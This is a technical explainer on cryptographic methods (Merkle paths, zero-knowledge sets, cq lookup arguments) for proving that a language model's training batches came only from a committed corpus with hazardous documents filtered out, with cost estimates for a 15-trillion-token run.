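# Proving that training batches were drawn only from a committed retained corpus

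## From a filtered corpus to a training batch

The developer of a language model can filter hazardous documents, such as papers on making viruses more transmissible, out of the training data before training starts. Outsiders cannot directly check the developer's claim that these documents never reached training, because the finished model is a large file of numbers, the training data usually stay secret, and the only complete record of training is on the developer's own machines. Cryptography can partly solve this problem. The developer publishes a short string that fixes the retained corpus (the documents left after filtering) without revealing it, then proves that every training batch came from that corpus. How much an outsider can conclude from this proof depends on what else links the batches to the released model.

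The question matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that users can disable any safety filter around such a model, remove its built-in safeguards by fine-tuning (training it a little further on their own data), and keep their copies whatever the developer later decides. Developers filter training data before the weights exist, so users cannot simply switch the filtering off. Developers have sometimes cited this filtering as a reason for releasing weights openly, according to *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), a post by the AI Security Institute, the British government's research body for AI risks.

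A regulator, or a company that wants to build on the model, has little evidence for deciding whether to accept that reason. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found no precise account in frontier developers' publications of what data they had filtered out, how, or how much. A year later, Casper and colleagues found that model cards, the fact sheets that accompany a release, still often omit the amount of filtered data. Governments may come to want the same assurance about each other. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) includes training data among the things states might make rules about, and warns of opponents who may have the skill and motive to cheat.

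A developer who shows the outsider a clean dataset may have trained on a different one, as Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024) observe in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*.

### What filtering achieves

This effort is worthwhile only if filtering changes what a model can do. *Deep Ignorance* offers unusually detailed public evidence on this question for language models. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with the same architecture but different data. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) of web text, followed by an "annealing" phase of 50 billion tokens with more scientific and instructional material. The researchers used WMDP-Bio, a public set of questions on dual-use biology, as a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

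Their stricter filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist of 6,178. That removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents. When the model had to answer questions without seeing the four options side by side, its accuracy fell from 36.3% to 24.4%, about the level of guessing. On multiple-choice questions it fell less, from 43.0% to 35.4%, even after the researchers had removed questions that a model could answer from the options alone. The average over four general benchmarks dropped by about half a percentage point. Even the most compute-intensive version of the filter added less than 1% to the computation for training.

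For open weights, the most important result is that the filtered models resisted tampering. The researchers fine-tuned their models on the biology papers behind the benchmark, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted substantially throughout, and lasted more than ten times as long as models whose safeguards were added after training. They could still be used for harm, because they answered well when the prompt included the relevant passage. No defence in the study withstood fine-tuning combined with such passages.

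Other evidence is mixed. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge, again as a harmless proxy, and found that filtering grows more effective with scale. Their largest models needed 7,000 times as much computation to learn the domain. But Casper and colleagues also report that OpenAI researchers found filtering ineffective when they applied it to the open-weight model gpt-oss, and that filtering seems to work better for whole fields of science than for narrow topics or for tendencies such as toxicity. Filtering gives little protection in protein models. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, filtered out viral proteins and then restored the lost performance by fine-tuning on the missing families, which cost about $80 in chip time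 for the largest models. For those models, even a perfect proof that the viral sequences never reached training would not protect against someone who has the sequences and can afford the fine-tuning.

### One document on its way to a batch

A textbook chapter on vaccine manufacture might mention Newcastle disease virus and inactivated vaccines. Both terms are on the blocklist of O'Brien and colleagues, so their strict filter would exclude the chapter. Their milder filter would send it to a small classifier model, which scores a long text piece by piece and excludes the whole text if any piece exceeds a threshold. Suppose the chapter passes this milder filter and joins the retained corpus.

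A tokeniser then turns the text into whole numbers, one per token. The chapter might become 3,000 tokens. Models train on sequences of a fixed length, such as 8,192 tokens, and padding every short document to that length would waste computation. *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the common practice of joining all the documents end to end, often with an end-of-text marker after each, and cutting the stream at regular intervals into packed sequences. If the chapter begins 7,000 tokens into one sequence, its first 1,192 tokens finish that sequence and the other 1,808 open the next. The training software then shuffles the sequences, so the two parts of the chapter may reach the model hundreds of thousands of steps apart.

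Ding and colleagues give a small example with five documents of 14, 7, 5, 2 and 3 tokens and sequences of eight tokens. Joining the documents in order and cutting after the 8th, 16th and 24th tokens splits three of them. Their alternative, Best-fit Packing, splits only documents that are too long for one sequence, then combines pieces that fit together. It also produces four sequences (8, 7, 6 + 2 and 5 + 3 tokens), but splits only the 14-token document, which no method could keep whole. On a web corpus of roughly a billion documents, Best-fit Packing needed only 0.0024% more sequences than joining and cutting.

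Training pipelines differ in whether they split documents across sequences. The documentation of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, describes a setting that carries the rest of a document over into the next sequence, typically on for pretraining and off for fine-tuning. *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language* (2026) reports packing the data in advance because the NeMo training framework would otherwise have split documents at arbitrary points. Whatever the method, software called the data loader finally selects packed sequences and passes them to the training step in batches.

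The packed sequence is therefore the natural unit for a proof about batches. The training step receives rows of 8,192 tokens, not whole documents. If the documents are as short as those in *Deep Ignorance*, which averaged about 1,200 tokens, one row holds pieces of seven or eight of them. To prove membership document by document, the developer would have to show which parts of which documents make up each row, and that the documents were cut in the right places. If the developer commits to the packed sequences instead, checking a batch only requires comparing its rows with the committed ones.

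Committing to the packed list requires the developer to settle the tokeniser, the order of the documents and the packing method beforehand, and someone has to check that the list comes from the retained documents. The settings matter because, with plain cutting, one extra token near the start of the stream shifts every later cut, so slightly different settings can produce almost entirely different lists from the same documents. Filtering by token, as Rathi and Radford do, further weakens the case for using the document as the unit, since a document can stay in the corpus while some of its tokens do not. Fine-tuning is simpler in this respect, and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) commits to individual examples.

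### A run of 894,000 steps

To make costs and risks easier to judge, we can use the example of a developer who trains for one pass over a retained corpus of 15 trillion tokens. That is thirty times as many tokens as in the pretraining phase of *Deep Ignorance*.

| | 15-trillion-token run | *Deep Ignorance*, pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 15 trillion | 500 billion |
| Tokens per sequence | 8,192 | 2,048 |
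| Packed sequences | about 1.83 billion | about 244 million |
| Sequences per batch | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Tokens per batch | 16.8 million | 4.2 million |
| Training steps | about 894,000 | 119,209 |

A small amount of hazardous text is easy to miss in a run of this size. The biology papers that O'Brien and colleagues used for their attacks come to about 150 million tokens, which would fill nine batches, or one hundred-thousandth of the run. A verifier who opened 1,000 batches at random would have about a 1% chance of finding one of the nine. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes in a footnote that methods for tracking large-scale computing can verify a rule about 90% of a model's training data, but may not be able to verify a rule about 100%, because a violation can be very small. A claim that excluded documents never reached training is a claim about 100% of the data. It is uncertain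 whether nine batches would do any harm. The *Deep Ignorance* models resisted two passes of training on the same papers, but the protein models' resistance failed quickly, and nobody can yet state a safe amount that holds across domains.

Real runs can also use more than one corpus and repeat some data. The annealing phase of *Deep Ignorance* drew on a second corpus of 89 million documents, for which the researchers sometimes used a different filter, so a commitment to the pretraining corpus alone would not have covered it. Filtering also shrank the data, so the filtered models needed slightly more than one pass to reach the same number of tokens. A proof therefore has to allow for some sequences appearing twice.

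### Hashes, commitments and proofs

A hash function turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length. For example, SHA-256 turns a packed sequence of 8,192 tokens into a 32-byte hash. Changing a single token produces an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two inputs with the same hash.

A commitment fixes a value without revealing it. Before training, the developer can commit to the random seed that determines the shuffling by hashing it together with a long random number, called a nonce, and publishing the result. Later the developer reveals the seed and nonce, and anyone can check them by recomputing the hash. The developer cannot switch to another seed, because that would require a second input with the same hash. Outsiders cannot discover the seed early by hashing likely seeds, because they do not know the nonce. Cryptographers call these two properties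 binding and hiding. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), a proposal for valuing training data, builds its commitments this way.

A Merkle tree extends the idea to a whole dataset. With four packed sequences, the developer hashes each one to get h1, h2, h3 and h4. Hashing h1 and h2 together gives h12, hashing h3 and h4 together gives h34, and hashing h12 and h34 together gives a single root, which the developer publishes. To show that the third sequence belongs to the set, the developer supplies the sequence and its Merkle path, which consists of the sibling hashes h4 and h12. The verifier hashes the sequence, combines the result with h4, combines that with h12, and checks that the final hash matches the root. The path's length grows with the logarithm of the number of sequences, so four sequences need two hashes and 1.83 billion need 31.

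The prover, here the developer, makes a claim, and the verifier checks it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* takes both terms from computer security and allows either a company or a government to be the prover. Two properties of a proof matter for what follows, soundness and zero knowledge. Suppose a colour-blind verifier holds two pens that are identical except that one is red and the other green, and the prover claims that they differ in colour. The verifier tosses a coin behind her back to decide whether to swap the pens, then shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. A prover who sees the colours always answers correctly, while a bluffer is right half the time and has less than a one in a million chance of passing twenty rounds. The test is sound because a false statement passes only with a small probability that can be calculated. It is zero-knowledge because the verifier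 ends up convinced that the colours differ without learning which pen is red.

*ZKBoost* (2026), a system for proving how a developer trained a model made of decision trees, requires a slightly stronger kind of soundness, in which a prover who passes must know a dataset and a model that fit the commitments. It also requires zero knowledge, meaning that the proof reveals nothing about the dataset or model beyond the commitments. A Merkle path alone is not zero-knowledge, because it reveals the sequence's position in the tree and the verifier needs the sequence or at least its hash. If the sequence was hashed without a nonce, anyone who sees the hash can use it to test guesses at the text.

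### Five links from filter to released weights

Between the filter and the file that the public downloads there are five places where the developer's claim can fail:

1. From filter to corpus. The retained corpus contains whatever the filter let through, mistakes included. In a labelled test, the blocklist of O'Brien and colleagues caught about 98% of the documents it should have caught. The rest would count as retained.
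2. From corpus to commitment. The published string has to stand for the filtered corpus. A developer could slip excluded documents back in before computing it, and nothing in the string would give this away.
3. From commitment to batches. Every sequence in the batches has to belong to the committed corpus.
4. From batches to updates. The changes to the weights have to result from those batches. A developer could record clean batches while feeding the chips something else, or insert extra steps between the recorded ones.
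5. From updates to released weights. The released file has to be the one that the last update produced. A developer could fine-tune the model after the last recorded step, or release a different model altogether.

A batch-membership proof shows an outsider that a list of batches contains only committed sequences, but not that anyone trained on the list. Even a very strong membership proof would not make up for weakness elsewhere in the verification process. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that a prover who wants to avoid detection will cheat wherever detection is least likely, so the whole process is about as strong as its weakest part.

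### Why membership is easier to prove than absence

We can prove that no excluded document was in the training batches by showing that every sequence in them comes from the retained corpus and that the retained corpus contains no excluded document. We need to establish the second condition only once, for the corpus, instead of at each of 894,000 steps.

A direct proof of absence would start from a list of forbidden texts, and the prover would have to rule out each one in every batch. In *Deep Ignorance*, the strict filter removed about 34.5 million pretraining documents. The list would also be hazardous because it collects the dangerous material in one place, and O'Brien and colleagues chose not to publish theirs. Forbidden text can also be hard to match. Packing cuts documents apart, so a forbidden paper might never appear whole even in a run that trained on all of it, and changing one word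 gives a paragraph a new hash. Neither splitting nor rewording gets forbidden text past a membership check, because a reworded copy of a forbidden paper fails unless that copy is also in the retained corpus.

A developer can prove that an exact string is absent from the committed corpus. If the developer sorts the hashes before building the Merkle tree, two neighbouring entries, say 42 and 58, show that 50 is missing. Each proof covers only one exact string, so it doesn't show that a model never saw a given paper in any form. In 2024, Reuel and colleagues left to future research the problem of verifying that a model did not train on a particular dataset or sample. The design in *Training Witnesses* (2026) uses separate queries for whether a sample was used and whether it was not.

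Membership checks accept anything in the allowed set, including text the filter missed. A news article that quotes an excluded paper at length but contains only one blocklist term stays in the retained corpus, and its sequences pass every membership check.

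## Merkle paths for every batch: Verifiable Fine-Tuning and a Delft prototype

The most direct batch-membership proof gives a Merkle path for every sequence in every batch. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* does this for developers adapting an existing language model to a set of instructions and responses. *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026) describes a prototype built at Delft University of Technology for much simpler models, which uses a more private technique related to the Merkle path. Both systems also aim to prove the weight updates, and the Delft prototype shows how easily that proof can become disconnected from the proof of batch membership.

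### What goes into a leaf

A Merkle root fixes only what the developer hashed into the leaves. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, each leaf is a hash of the example, its label and some metadata, joined end to end:

leaf = H(example ‖ label ‖ metadata)

The metadata give the example's source, its licence and the version of the code that preprocessed it, so nobody can edit a licence entry later without changing the root.

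Other designs put less or more into the leaf. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* builds its root from document IDs alone, so a developer could keep an ID and change the text it refers to, unless the ID is a hash of that text. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), which deals with tampering in sound data, combines the ID and label with a hash of the raw recording and a hash of the features computed from it. An inspector who later gets both files can check each against the leaf and recompute the features from the recording.

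A packed sequence would need something similar. Its leaf could cover the 8,192 tokens, the filter version, and the hash and cutting points of each of the seven or eight documents whose pieces fill the row. The leaf would still record only the developer's claim that the documents passed the filter.

### Public and private sampling

The developer also needs a rule for choosing which leaves go into which batch. With public sampling, the developer publishes a seed, and a pseudorandom generator turns the seed and the step number into a list of positions in the tree. For example, anyone can compute the 2,048 positions for step 500,000, and the developer supplies the path for each. The path confirms both membership and position, because each binary digit of the position determines whether the next sibling hash goes on the left or the right. The developer therefore cannot substitute one committed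 sequence for another without detection.

*OVIG* (2026), a protocol for checking training by replaying parts of it, relies on the same idea. The task description commits to the dataset's root and fixes the random seeds and data order before training starts, so outside checkers can rebuild the batches.

Some designs derive the seed from the data, because a developer who picks it freely can try many seeds and keep the order they like best. The rule must also specify whether a position can be drawn twice. If the generator drew 1.83 billion positions independently from the 15-trillion-token corpus, about 37% of the sequences would never be drawn and many others would repeat, so a single pass needs a shuffled list instead.

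With private sampling, the developer keeps the positions secret and proves in zero knowledge that it knows positions and paths leading to the published root. The verifier learns that the batch came from the corpus, but not which part of it. In the fine-tuning experiments, this raised the proving time per step from 16.8 to 17.9 seconds and the proof size from 220 to 238 kilobytes. An attacker trained to guess from the proofs whether a hidden batch contained a given example did no better than chance.

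When positions are hidden, outsiders can no longer rebuild a batch and replay the step. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* suggests alternating between public and private stretches of training. Hidden positions would also let a developer train repeatedly on the same few thousand sequences and still pass every membership check.

### Quotas on what the batches contain

The paper's quotas limit this kind of imbalance. For each step t, a selection vector e_t has one entry per example in the dataset, 1 if the example is in the batch and 0 if not. A matrix M assigns examples to bins, such as "medical" or "finance", so that M·e_t counts how many examples the batch takes from each bin. The developer proves that the counts, added up over an epoch (one pass through the data), stay within a list of ceilings γ:

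Σ M·e_t ≤ γ

Suppose examples 1, 2 and 3 are general and examples 4 and 5 are medical, and an epoch may use at most three general examples and one medical example. A first batch of examples 1 and 4 brings each count to one. If the next batch takes examples 2 and 5, the medical count reaches two, which exceeds its ceiling, so the developer cannot produce a valid proof for the epoch. The verifier does not see the examples or their positions.

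Quotas could also be useful for a retained corpus. A developer could cap the share of documents that narrowly passed the filter, or limit each source to a fixed number of passes. But the bins depend on metadata labels, so a mislabelled document counts against the wrong quota.

Counting with the selection vector also takes a lot of computation at this scale, because the vector would have 1.83 billion entries at each of 894,000 steps, or about 1.6 quadrillion in all. Reading the bin from each chosen leaf and adding one to that bin's counter gives the same totals with work proportional to the batch size.

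### How far to trust the figures

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* reports 16.8 seconds per step for sequences of 2,048 tokens and small adapters, which are extra matrices that are the only weights to change. The final proof is 4.1 megabytes, and a laptop checks it in 181 milliseconds. Perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, rose by 2.2%. The paper reports no quota violations in any run.

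The evidence behind these numbers is weak. The paper never names the language model it fine-tuned, and it promises scripts and software containers without saying where to find them. It describes training for a single epoch on a main dataset of 200,000 pairs, which takes 3,125 steps at 64 pairs per batch. Yet its "per-epoch" proofs cover 10,000 steps, and it proposes making every tenth epoch public. The quota ceilings add up to 15,600 items per epoch, so they can cover only a small part of that dataset.

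The step times are also hard to believe. Sharma reports that Kaizen, an earlier system for proving neural network training, needed 15 minutes for one step of a 10-million-parameter image model with 16 images per batch. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning* claims a language-model step with 64 sequences in about a fiftieth of that time. Adapters reduce the number of weights that change, but the calculation still runs through the whole frozen model.

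Long passages of the related-work section cover recognising gestures from Wi-Fi signals, eavesdropping on keystrokes and estimating lung function without contact, which have little to do with the subject. The reference list also gives the wrong names for Kaizen's authors. The leaf format, the two kinds of sampling and the quotas are standard cryptography and make sense whether or not the experiments took place as described. The timings are not a sound basis for budgeting until someone reproduces them on a named model.

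### Zero-knowledge sets

Sharma starts from a different problem, in which a bank suspects that a financial technology company has trained a credit-scoring model on stolen customer records, but showing the records to an auditor might break data protection law. The bank therefore publishes a commitment to its records, and the company publishes a commitment to its training data before training starts. After training, the auditor learns which training records also belong to the bank, without seeing any of them.

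The membership check comes from *Zero-Knowledge Sets* (Micali, Rabin and Kilian, 2003). The paper's construction lets someone commit to a set of strings and later prove whether any given string is in the set, without revealing anything else about the set. A sorted Merkle tree, by contrast, exposes two neighbouring hashes with every proof of absence.

The construction uses a binary tree with a leaf position for every possible hash value. With the 128 levels used in Sharma's experiments, the tree has far too many positions to store, so the bank builds only the branches that lead to real records and ends the unused branches with special nodes. Every node holds a commitment of the form g^m · h^r, where m is the content, r is a random number, and g and h are public. On the real branches, nobody knows which power of g equals h, so the bank cannot change the content later.

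At a cap, the bank chooses h = g^e with a secret e. The commitment is then g^(m + e·r), and the bank can open it as any content by adjusting r. For example, suppose exponents wrap around at 7 and e is 3. A cap made with m = 5 and r = 2 has the exponent 5 + 3·2 = 11, which wraps to 4. The content 0 with r = 6 gives 0 + 3·6 = 18, which also wraps to 4, so the bank can open the same cap as 0.

To prove that a record is absent, the bank follows the real branches down to a cap, then makes up the rest of the branch so that it ends in a 0, meaning "nothing here". It cannot do this for a record in the set, because every node on that record's path is of the fixed kind.

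In Sharma's scenario, a match is unwanted because it means that the company used the bank's data. For a retained corpus, the set instead contains the permitted sequences, so every sequence in the batches has to match.

### A commitment that doubles as a lookup key

The auditor needs to look up a secret record in a secret set. Sharma treats a record's features and label as the values of a polynomial at the points 0, 1, 2 and so on, and commits to that polynomial with a standard scheme called KZG. The resulting commitment is 48 bytes long. The calculation uses no randomness, so the bank and the company get the same commitment for the same record without communicating.

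The company publishes these strings as part of its commitment to the training data. The auditor uses a string from the public list as the key and checks the bank's proof that the key is or is not in the set. If the key were a hash of the raw record, the company would also need a zero-knowledge proof that its secret record hashes to that key.

The lack of randomness lets anyone test guesses against the published strings, as with a hash made without a nonce. Sharma acknowledges that this is a real concern when features have few possible values. A language-model developer holds both the retained corpus and the batches, so it can avoid this problem by adding a nonce to each sequence once and using the same salted hash in both places.

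### The error list that nothing tied to the labels

Sharma's prototype proves training steps for linear and logistic regression, which predict a value from a weighted sum of features. For linear regression, the gradient for feature j is

g_j = Σ sel_i · err_i · x_ij

where sel_i is 1 if record i is in the batch and 0 otherwise, err_i is the prediction minus the label, and x_ij is the value of the feature. The trainer commits to the list of errors and proves that the sum is right.

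Sharma found that the linear regression verifier never checked the errors against the labels. If the model predicts 0.3 for a record labelled 1, the error should be −0.7, but the trainer could enter +0.7 and push the weights the other way. The model has 24 weights, one for each of the 23 features and one for the constant term. A trainer with at least 24 sufficiently varied records in the batch could therefore solve linear equations to find errors that produce any update it chose. Every record would come from the committed dataset and every multiplication would be correct, yet the weights could move as if the model had trained on other data.

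Sharma's correction turns each list into a polynomial and checks at one random point that the committed errors equal the predictions minus the labels. If the two sides differ for any record, they will almost certainly differ at that point too. For 256 records, the chance of missing a difference is at most 8 divided by the size of the number system. The security analysis assumes a size of about 2^255, which makes the chance negligible, but the benchmark code uses 2^61 − 1, which raises the limit to about one in 2^58. The trainer computes the random point from a hash and can keep trying in private, so this protection is weaker than it sounds.

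The published pseudocode still has a similar gap because the verifier does not check that each entry in the selection list is 0 or 1. A trainer who enters values such as 5 or −2 can rescale each record's contribution and, as long as the errors are not zero, can again choose the update. Adding a standard proof that sel_i · (sel_i − 1) = 0 for every record would close this gap.

Sharma names another weakness as the main open problem. The company commits to its data twice, once by column for the training proof and once by row for the membership check. Nothing proves that both commitments cover the same data, so the company could train on one dataset and offer the rows of another for inspection.

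### What the benchmark measured

The benchmark used a Taiwanese bank's records of credit-card clients, with up to 23 features. The whole committed dataset was 256 records, less than 1% of the 30,000 available, though the abstract gives 256 as the maximum batch size. With 256 records, proving one step took about three seconds, checking it took about half a second, and the proof was 80 kilobytes. Each membership proof added about 20 kilobytes and 4.5 milliseconds.

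In a separate test with 4,096 training records, Sharma varied the share that came from the bank between 5% and 100%, and the auditor classified every record correctly. The test shows that honest proofs pass, but it included no forged proofs and so did not check whether those would fail.

The time to prove a step grows with the whole dataset, because the selection list has an entry for every record, whether or not it is in the batch. Sharma estimates six minutes per step for all 30,000 records. At that rate, proving a single step of a model with 24 weights would take about 248 days for 1.83 billion records. Merkle paths scale better with dataset size, since the developer has to prove membership only for the sequences in the batch.

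### The price of a full pass

For the 15-trillion-token run, the least demanding check uses no zero-knowledge proof. The developer publishes the salted hashes of all 1.83 billion packed sequences, which take up about 59 gigabytes at 32 bytes each. The verifier rebuilds the tree with about 1.83 billion hash computations, which takes one processor core about six minutes at five million per second. The verifier can then check a batch by looking up its 2,048 hashes in the list. Sending a separate path of 31 hashes for every sequence would take 1.8 terabytes without proving anything more.

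If the developer wants to hide which sequences are in each batch, it has to put the paths inside a zero-knowledge proof. The work of proving is usually measured by the number of constraints, the small equations that make up the statement to be proved. One published estimate, from work on checking a sample of training steps, is about 1,500 constraints for a path of depth 30. At that rate, each batch needs about 3.1 million constraints and the full pass about 2.7 trillion.

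The estimate depends heavily on the hash function and the proof system. SHA-256 is quick on an ordinary processor but very slow to prove, so designers use hashes made for proofs, such as Poseidon. In one common proof format, a depth-30 path with Poseidon needs about 7,100 constraints, which would raise the total to 13 trillion. *Poseidon*, the paper that introduced the hash, reports proving membership among a billion items in less than a second. At one second per sequence, the full pass would take 58 years on one machine or three weeks on a thousand. *On Efficient and Secure Compression Modes for Arithmetization-Oriented Hashing* cuts proving time by a factor of up to 2.5 compared with Poseidon in binary trees, partly by giving each node more than two children.

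A developer who uses every sequence exactly once can cut the number of constraints much further. The separate paths contain about 57 billion hashes, but the whole tree has only 1.83 billion internal nodes. The developer could rebuild the tree once inside the proof, then show that the batches are a reordering of its leaves. At 50 constraints per hash, rebuilding the tree takes about 92 billion constraints instead of 2.7 trillion. Lookup arguments also reduce the number of constraints when batches repeat or omit some sequences.

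All these methods work only on hashes. An update proof needs the tokens themselves as input and must show that they hash to the committed leaf.

That extra hashing can easily take more computation than the path. A token from a vocabulary of up to 262,144 entries fits into 18 bits, and each number in such a proof can hold about 14 tokens, so a sequence of 8,192 tokens fills 586 numbers. A hash that takes in two numbers at a time needs 293 rounds for the sequence, compared with 31 for the path. If each token is stored in its own number, the sequence needs 4,096 rounds.

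| What the developer proves | Hashes per sequence | Constraints for the full pass |
|---|---|---|
| One path per sequence | 31 | 2.7 trillion |
| Path and tokens, 14 tokens per number | 324 | about 30 trillion |
| Path and tokens, one token per number | 4,127 | about 380 trillion |

The middle row excludes unpacking the tokens, which can take more computation than the hashing if the proof splits every number into bits.

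Sharma's prototype avoids this overhead because its training proof takes the data from the column commitments and never opens a row. But this also lets the company train on one dataset and show the auditor another. Preventing that would require a single commitment for both purposes or a proof that the two commitments agree, and either would add overhead.

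## Lookup arguments over a corpus-sized table: Caulk, cq and segment lookups

With a lookup argument, the developer treats the committed corpus as a table and uses one equation to prove that every entry of a batch appears in it. This requires no hashing inside the proof, whereas proving a Merkle path in zero knowledge requires recomputing 31 hashes for every sequence.

*SoK*, a survey of lookup arguments by Hafezi, Anthoine and colleagues, defines the lookup relation between two lists, a table t of N values and a batch f of n values. The relation holds if every f_i equals some t_j. A batch may repeat values and need not use every table entry. The verifier usually holds only a short commitment to the batch. In the 15-trillion-token run, the table could hold the salted hashes of all 1.83 billion packed sequences, and each batch would be a list of 2,048 of those hashes.

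In practice, most lookups use small or very regular tables, for example to check that a number lies in a range or to evaluate an activation function. The fastest methods for large tables depend on that regularity. The hashes of a corpus have no pattern, so the developer needs a method that works for any table.

### One equation for a whole batch

Take the table 3, 5, 7, 11 and the batch 5, 5, 11. We can write the batch as the polynomial (X − 5)(X − 5)(X − 11). A polynomial splits into such factors in only one way, so every batch value is in the table exactly when

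∏ (X − f_i) = ∏ (X − t_j)^m_j

for some counts m_j. Here the counts are 0, 2, 0 and 1.

The exponents make this equation expensive to prove for a large table. Ulrich Haböck proposed a way round this in 2022, which is to take the logarithmic derivative of both sides, meaning the derivative of each polynomial divided by the polynomial itself. Products become sums, and exponents become ordinary multipliers:

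Σ 1/(X − f_i) = Σ m_j/(X − t_j)

The verifier checks this at one random number γ (unrelated to the quota ceilings in the previous section). With γ = 13, the two sides are:

- Batch: 1/8 + 1/8 + 1/2 = 3/4
- Table: 0/10 + 2/8 + 0/6 + 1/2 = 3/4

Suppose the developer replaces one of the 5s with 6, which is not in the table. The batch side becomes 1/8 + 1/7 + 1/2 = 43/56. As X approaches 6, the term 1/(X − 6) grows without limit, while the table side stays finite whatever the counts are. The two sides are therefore different functions and can agree at fewer than n + N values of γ, or fewer than 1.84 billion in the running example. These proof systems typically calculate with whole numbers modulo a prime of about 254 bits, so the chance that γ is one of those values is below one in 2^220.

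This protection fails if the developer learns γ before fixing the counts. Knowing that γ = 13, the developer needs table terms that add up to 43/56. It can keep the count for 11 at 1, which contributes 28/56, and set the count for 5 to 15/7, which contributes the missing 15/56. In modular arithmetic, 15/7 is an ordinary whole number. Modulo 101, it is 31, because 7 · 31 = 217 leaves a remainder of 15. The same counts fail at γ = 14, where the two sides differ by 1/504. The developer therefore has to commit to both the batch and the counts before learning γ. In a proof without live interaction, γ comes from a hash of those commitments.

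### How cq avoids the table

The table side has 1.83 billion terms, far too many to compute for each of 894,000 batches. But a batch of 2,048 sequences has at most 2,048 nonzero counts, so almost every term is zero. *cq* (Eagen, Fiore and Gabizon, 2022) uses this to make the work per batch independent of the table's size. Its name is short for "cached quotients", which the developer computes once, before training.

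Like the Delft prototype, cq treats each list as the values of a polynomial at fixed points and commits to the polynomial with KZG. Adding the commitments to two polynomials gives the commitment to the sum of the polynomials.

Avramov, Lycklama and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, a system for proving that a search engine searched its index correctly, set out the procedure. Let t now stand for the polynomial that represents the whole table, and Z for a polynomial that is zero at all N of the table's points. For every table entry, the developer prepares and stores two commitments:

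- one to L_j, the polynomial that equals 1 at the entry's own point and 0 at all the others;
- one to the cached quotient q_j = L_j · (t_j − t) / Z.

The division leaves no remainder because L_j is zero at every point except one, where t_j − t is zero. Preparing all N quotients takes time proportional to N log N.

For each batch, the developer then does the following:

1. It commits to the batch and the counts. The commitment to the counts is a sum of at most 2,048 stored commitments, each multiplied by its count.
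2. It obtains γ.
3. It commits to a list A with the entries m_j/(γ − t_j) and a list B with the entries 1/(γ − f_i). In the small example, A is (0, 1/4, 0, 1/2) and B is (1/8, 1/8, 1/2).
4. It proves that both lists have the right entries.
5. It proves that A and B have the same sum.

Without the cached quotients, step 4 would bring back the whole table. List A is right if A · (γ − t) − m is zero at all N points, which means that Z divides it, and the result of that division is a polynomial roughly as long as the table. But m_j equals A_j · (γ − t_j), so γ cancels out and the result is simply

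Σ A_j · q_j

The developer multiplies each cached quotient it needs by A_j and adds the results. The small example needs two, q_2/4 + q_4/2, and a real batch needs at most 2,048. Because the cached quotients do not depend on γ, the developer can reuse them for every batch. Checking list B involves only the batch's own points and takes time proportional to n log n.

### From Caulk to cq

The idea of shifting table work into preprocessing is slightly older. *Caulk* (Zapico, Buterin and colleagues, 2022) presented the first lookup argument whose proving time grows more slowly than the table. The paper reports that it is 100 times faster than Merkle proofs inside a general-purpose proof, even when those use the proof-friendly hash Poseidon. If that speedup held at the size of the example corpus, a full pass would take one machine about seven months instead of 58 years.

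Caulk scales poorly to large batches because its proving time includes a term that grows with the square of the batch size. Hafezi and colleagues compare how the work grows in Caulk and other methods. The last column gives the results of their formulas for a batch of 2,048 and a table of 2^31 entries, the next power of two above 1.83 billion.

| Method | Growth of proving work | For one batch |
|---|---|---|
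| Plookup, without table preprocessing | (N + n) log(N + n) | 67 billion |
| Caulk | n² + n log N | 4.3 million |
| Baloo and flookup | n log² n | 248,000 |
| cq | n log n | 23,000 |

The formulas leave out constant factors, so the numbers show how the methods scale but not how long they take. A developer could reduce Caulk's quadratic term by splitting each batch into smaller groups. With 64 groups of 32 sequences, the total falls from 4.3 million to about 129,000, but each training step needs 64 proofs.

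*Atlas* shows that cq works on a large table in practice. Avramov and colleagues proved searches over 100 million vectors in 2.0 seconds each, compared with 0.8 seconds over one million. Proving took longer because the searches were longer; cq lookups do not get slower as the table grows. The example corpus has about 18 times as many entries as their largest index.

### Setup, preprocessing and secrecy at 1.83 billion entries

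KZG needs a trusted setup, in which someone picks a secret number s, publishes its powers s, s², s³ and so on in disguised form, and then destroys s. Anyone who still knows s can forge proofs, so the developer must not run the setup alone. Normally several parties contribute in turn, and the setup is safe if at least one of them deletes its share of the secret. A regulator that takes part needs to trust only itself. The list of powers must be as long as the table, and 2^31 powers at 48 bytes each take up about 103 gigabytes.

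Preprocessing is done only once, but it takes a lot of computation. Hafezi and colleagues estimate that a table of 2^32 entries needs about 2^37 operations on elliptic-curve points, which would take days even on a powerful server. The example table needs about half as many. Graphics chips are much faster. Avramov and colleagues preprocessed a table of 2^27 entries in 1,411 seconds on a single H100. Multiplying that by sixteen for the example table gives a little over six hours, though the true figure would probably be higher because the results alone would exceed the chip's memory. The developer would also need a different elliptic curve, because the one used in those experiments, BN254, supports power-of-two tables only up to 2^28 entries. BLS12-381, another common choice, supports up to 2^32.

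These numbers are a serious obstacle for cryptographers who want to run proofs on ordinary servers, but a day or so on a few chips is a negligible expense for a company training on 15 trillion tokens. The company must settle the corpus first, however, because any later change to the table, such as removing more documents halfway through training, means preprocessing the new table from scratch.

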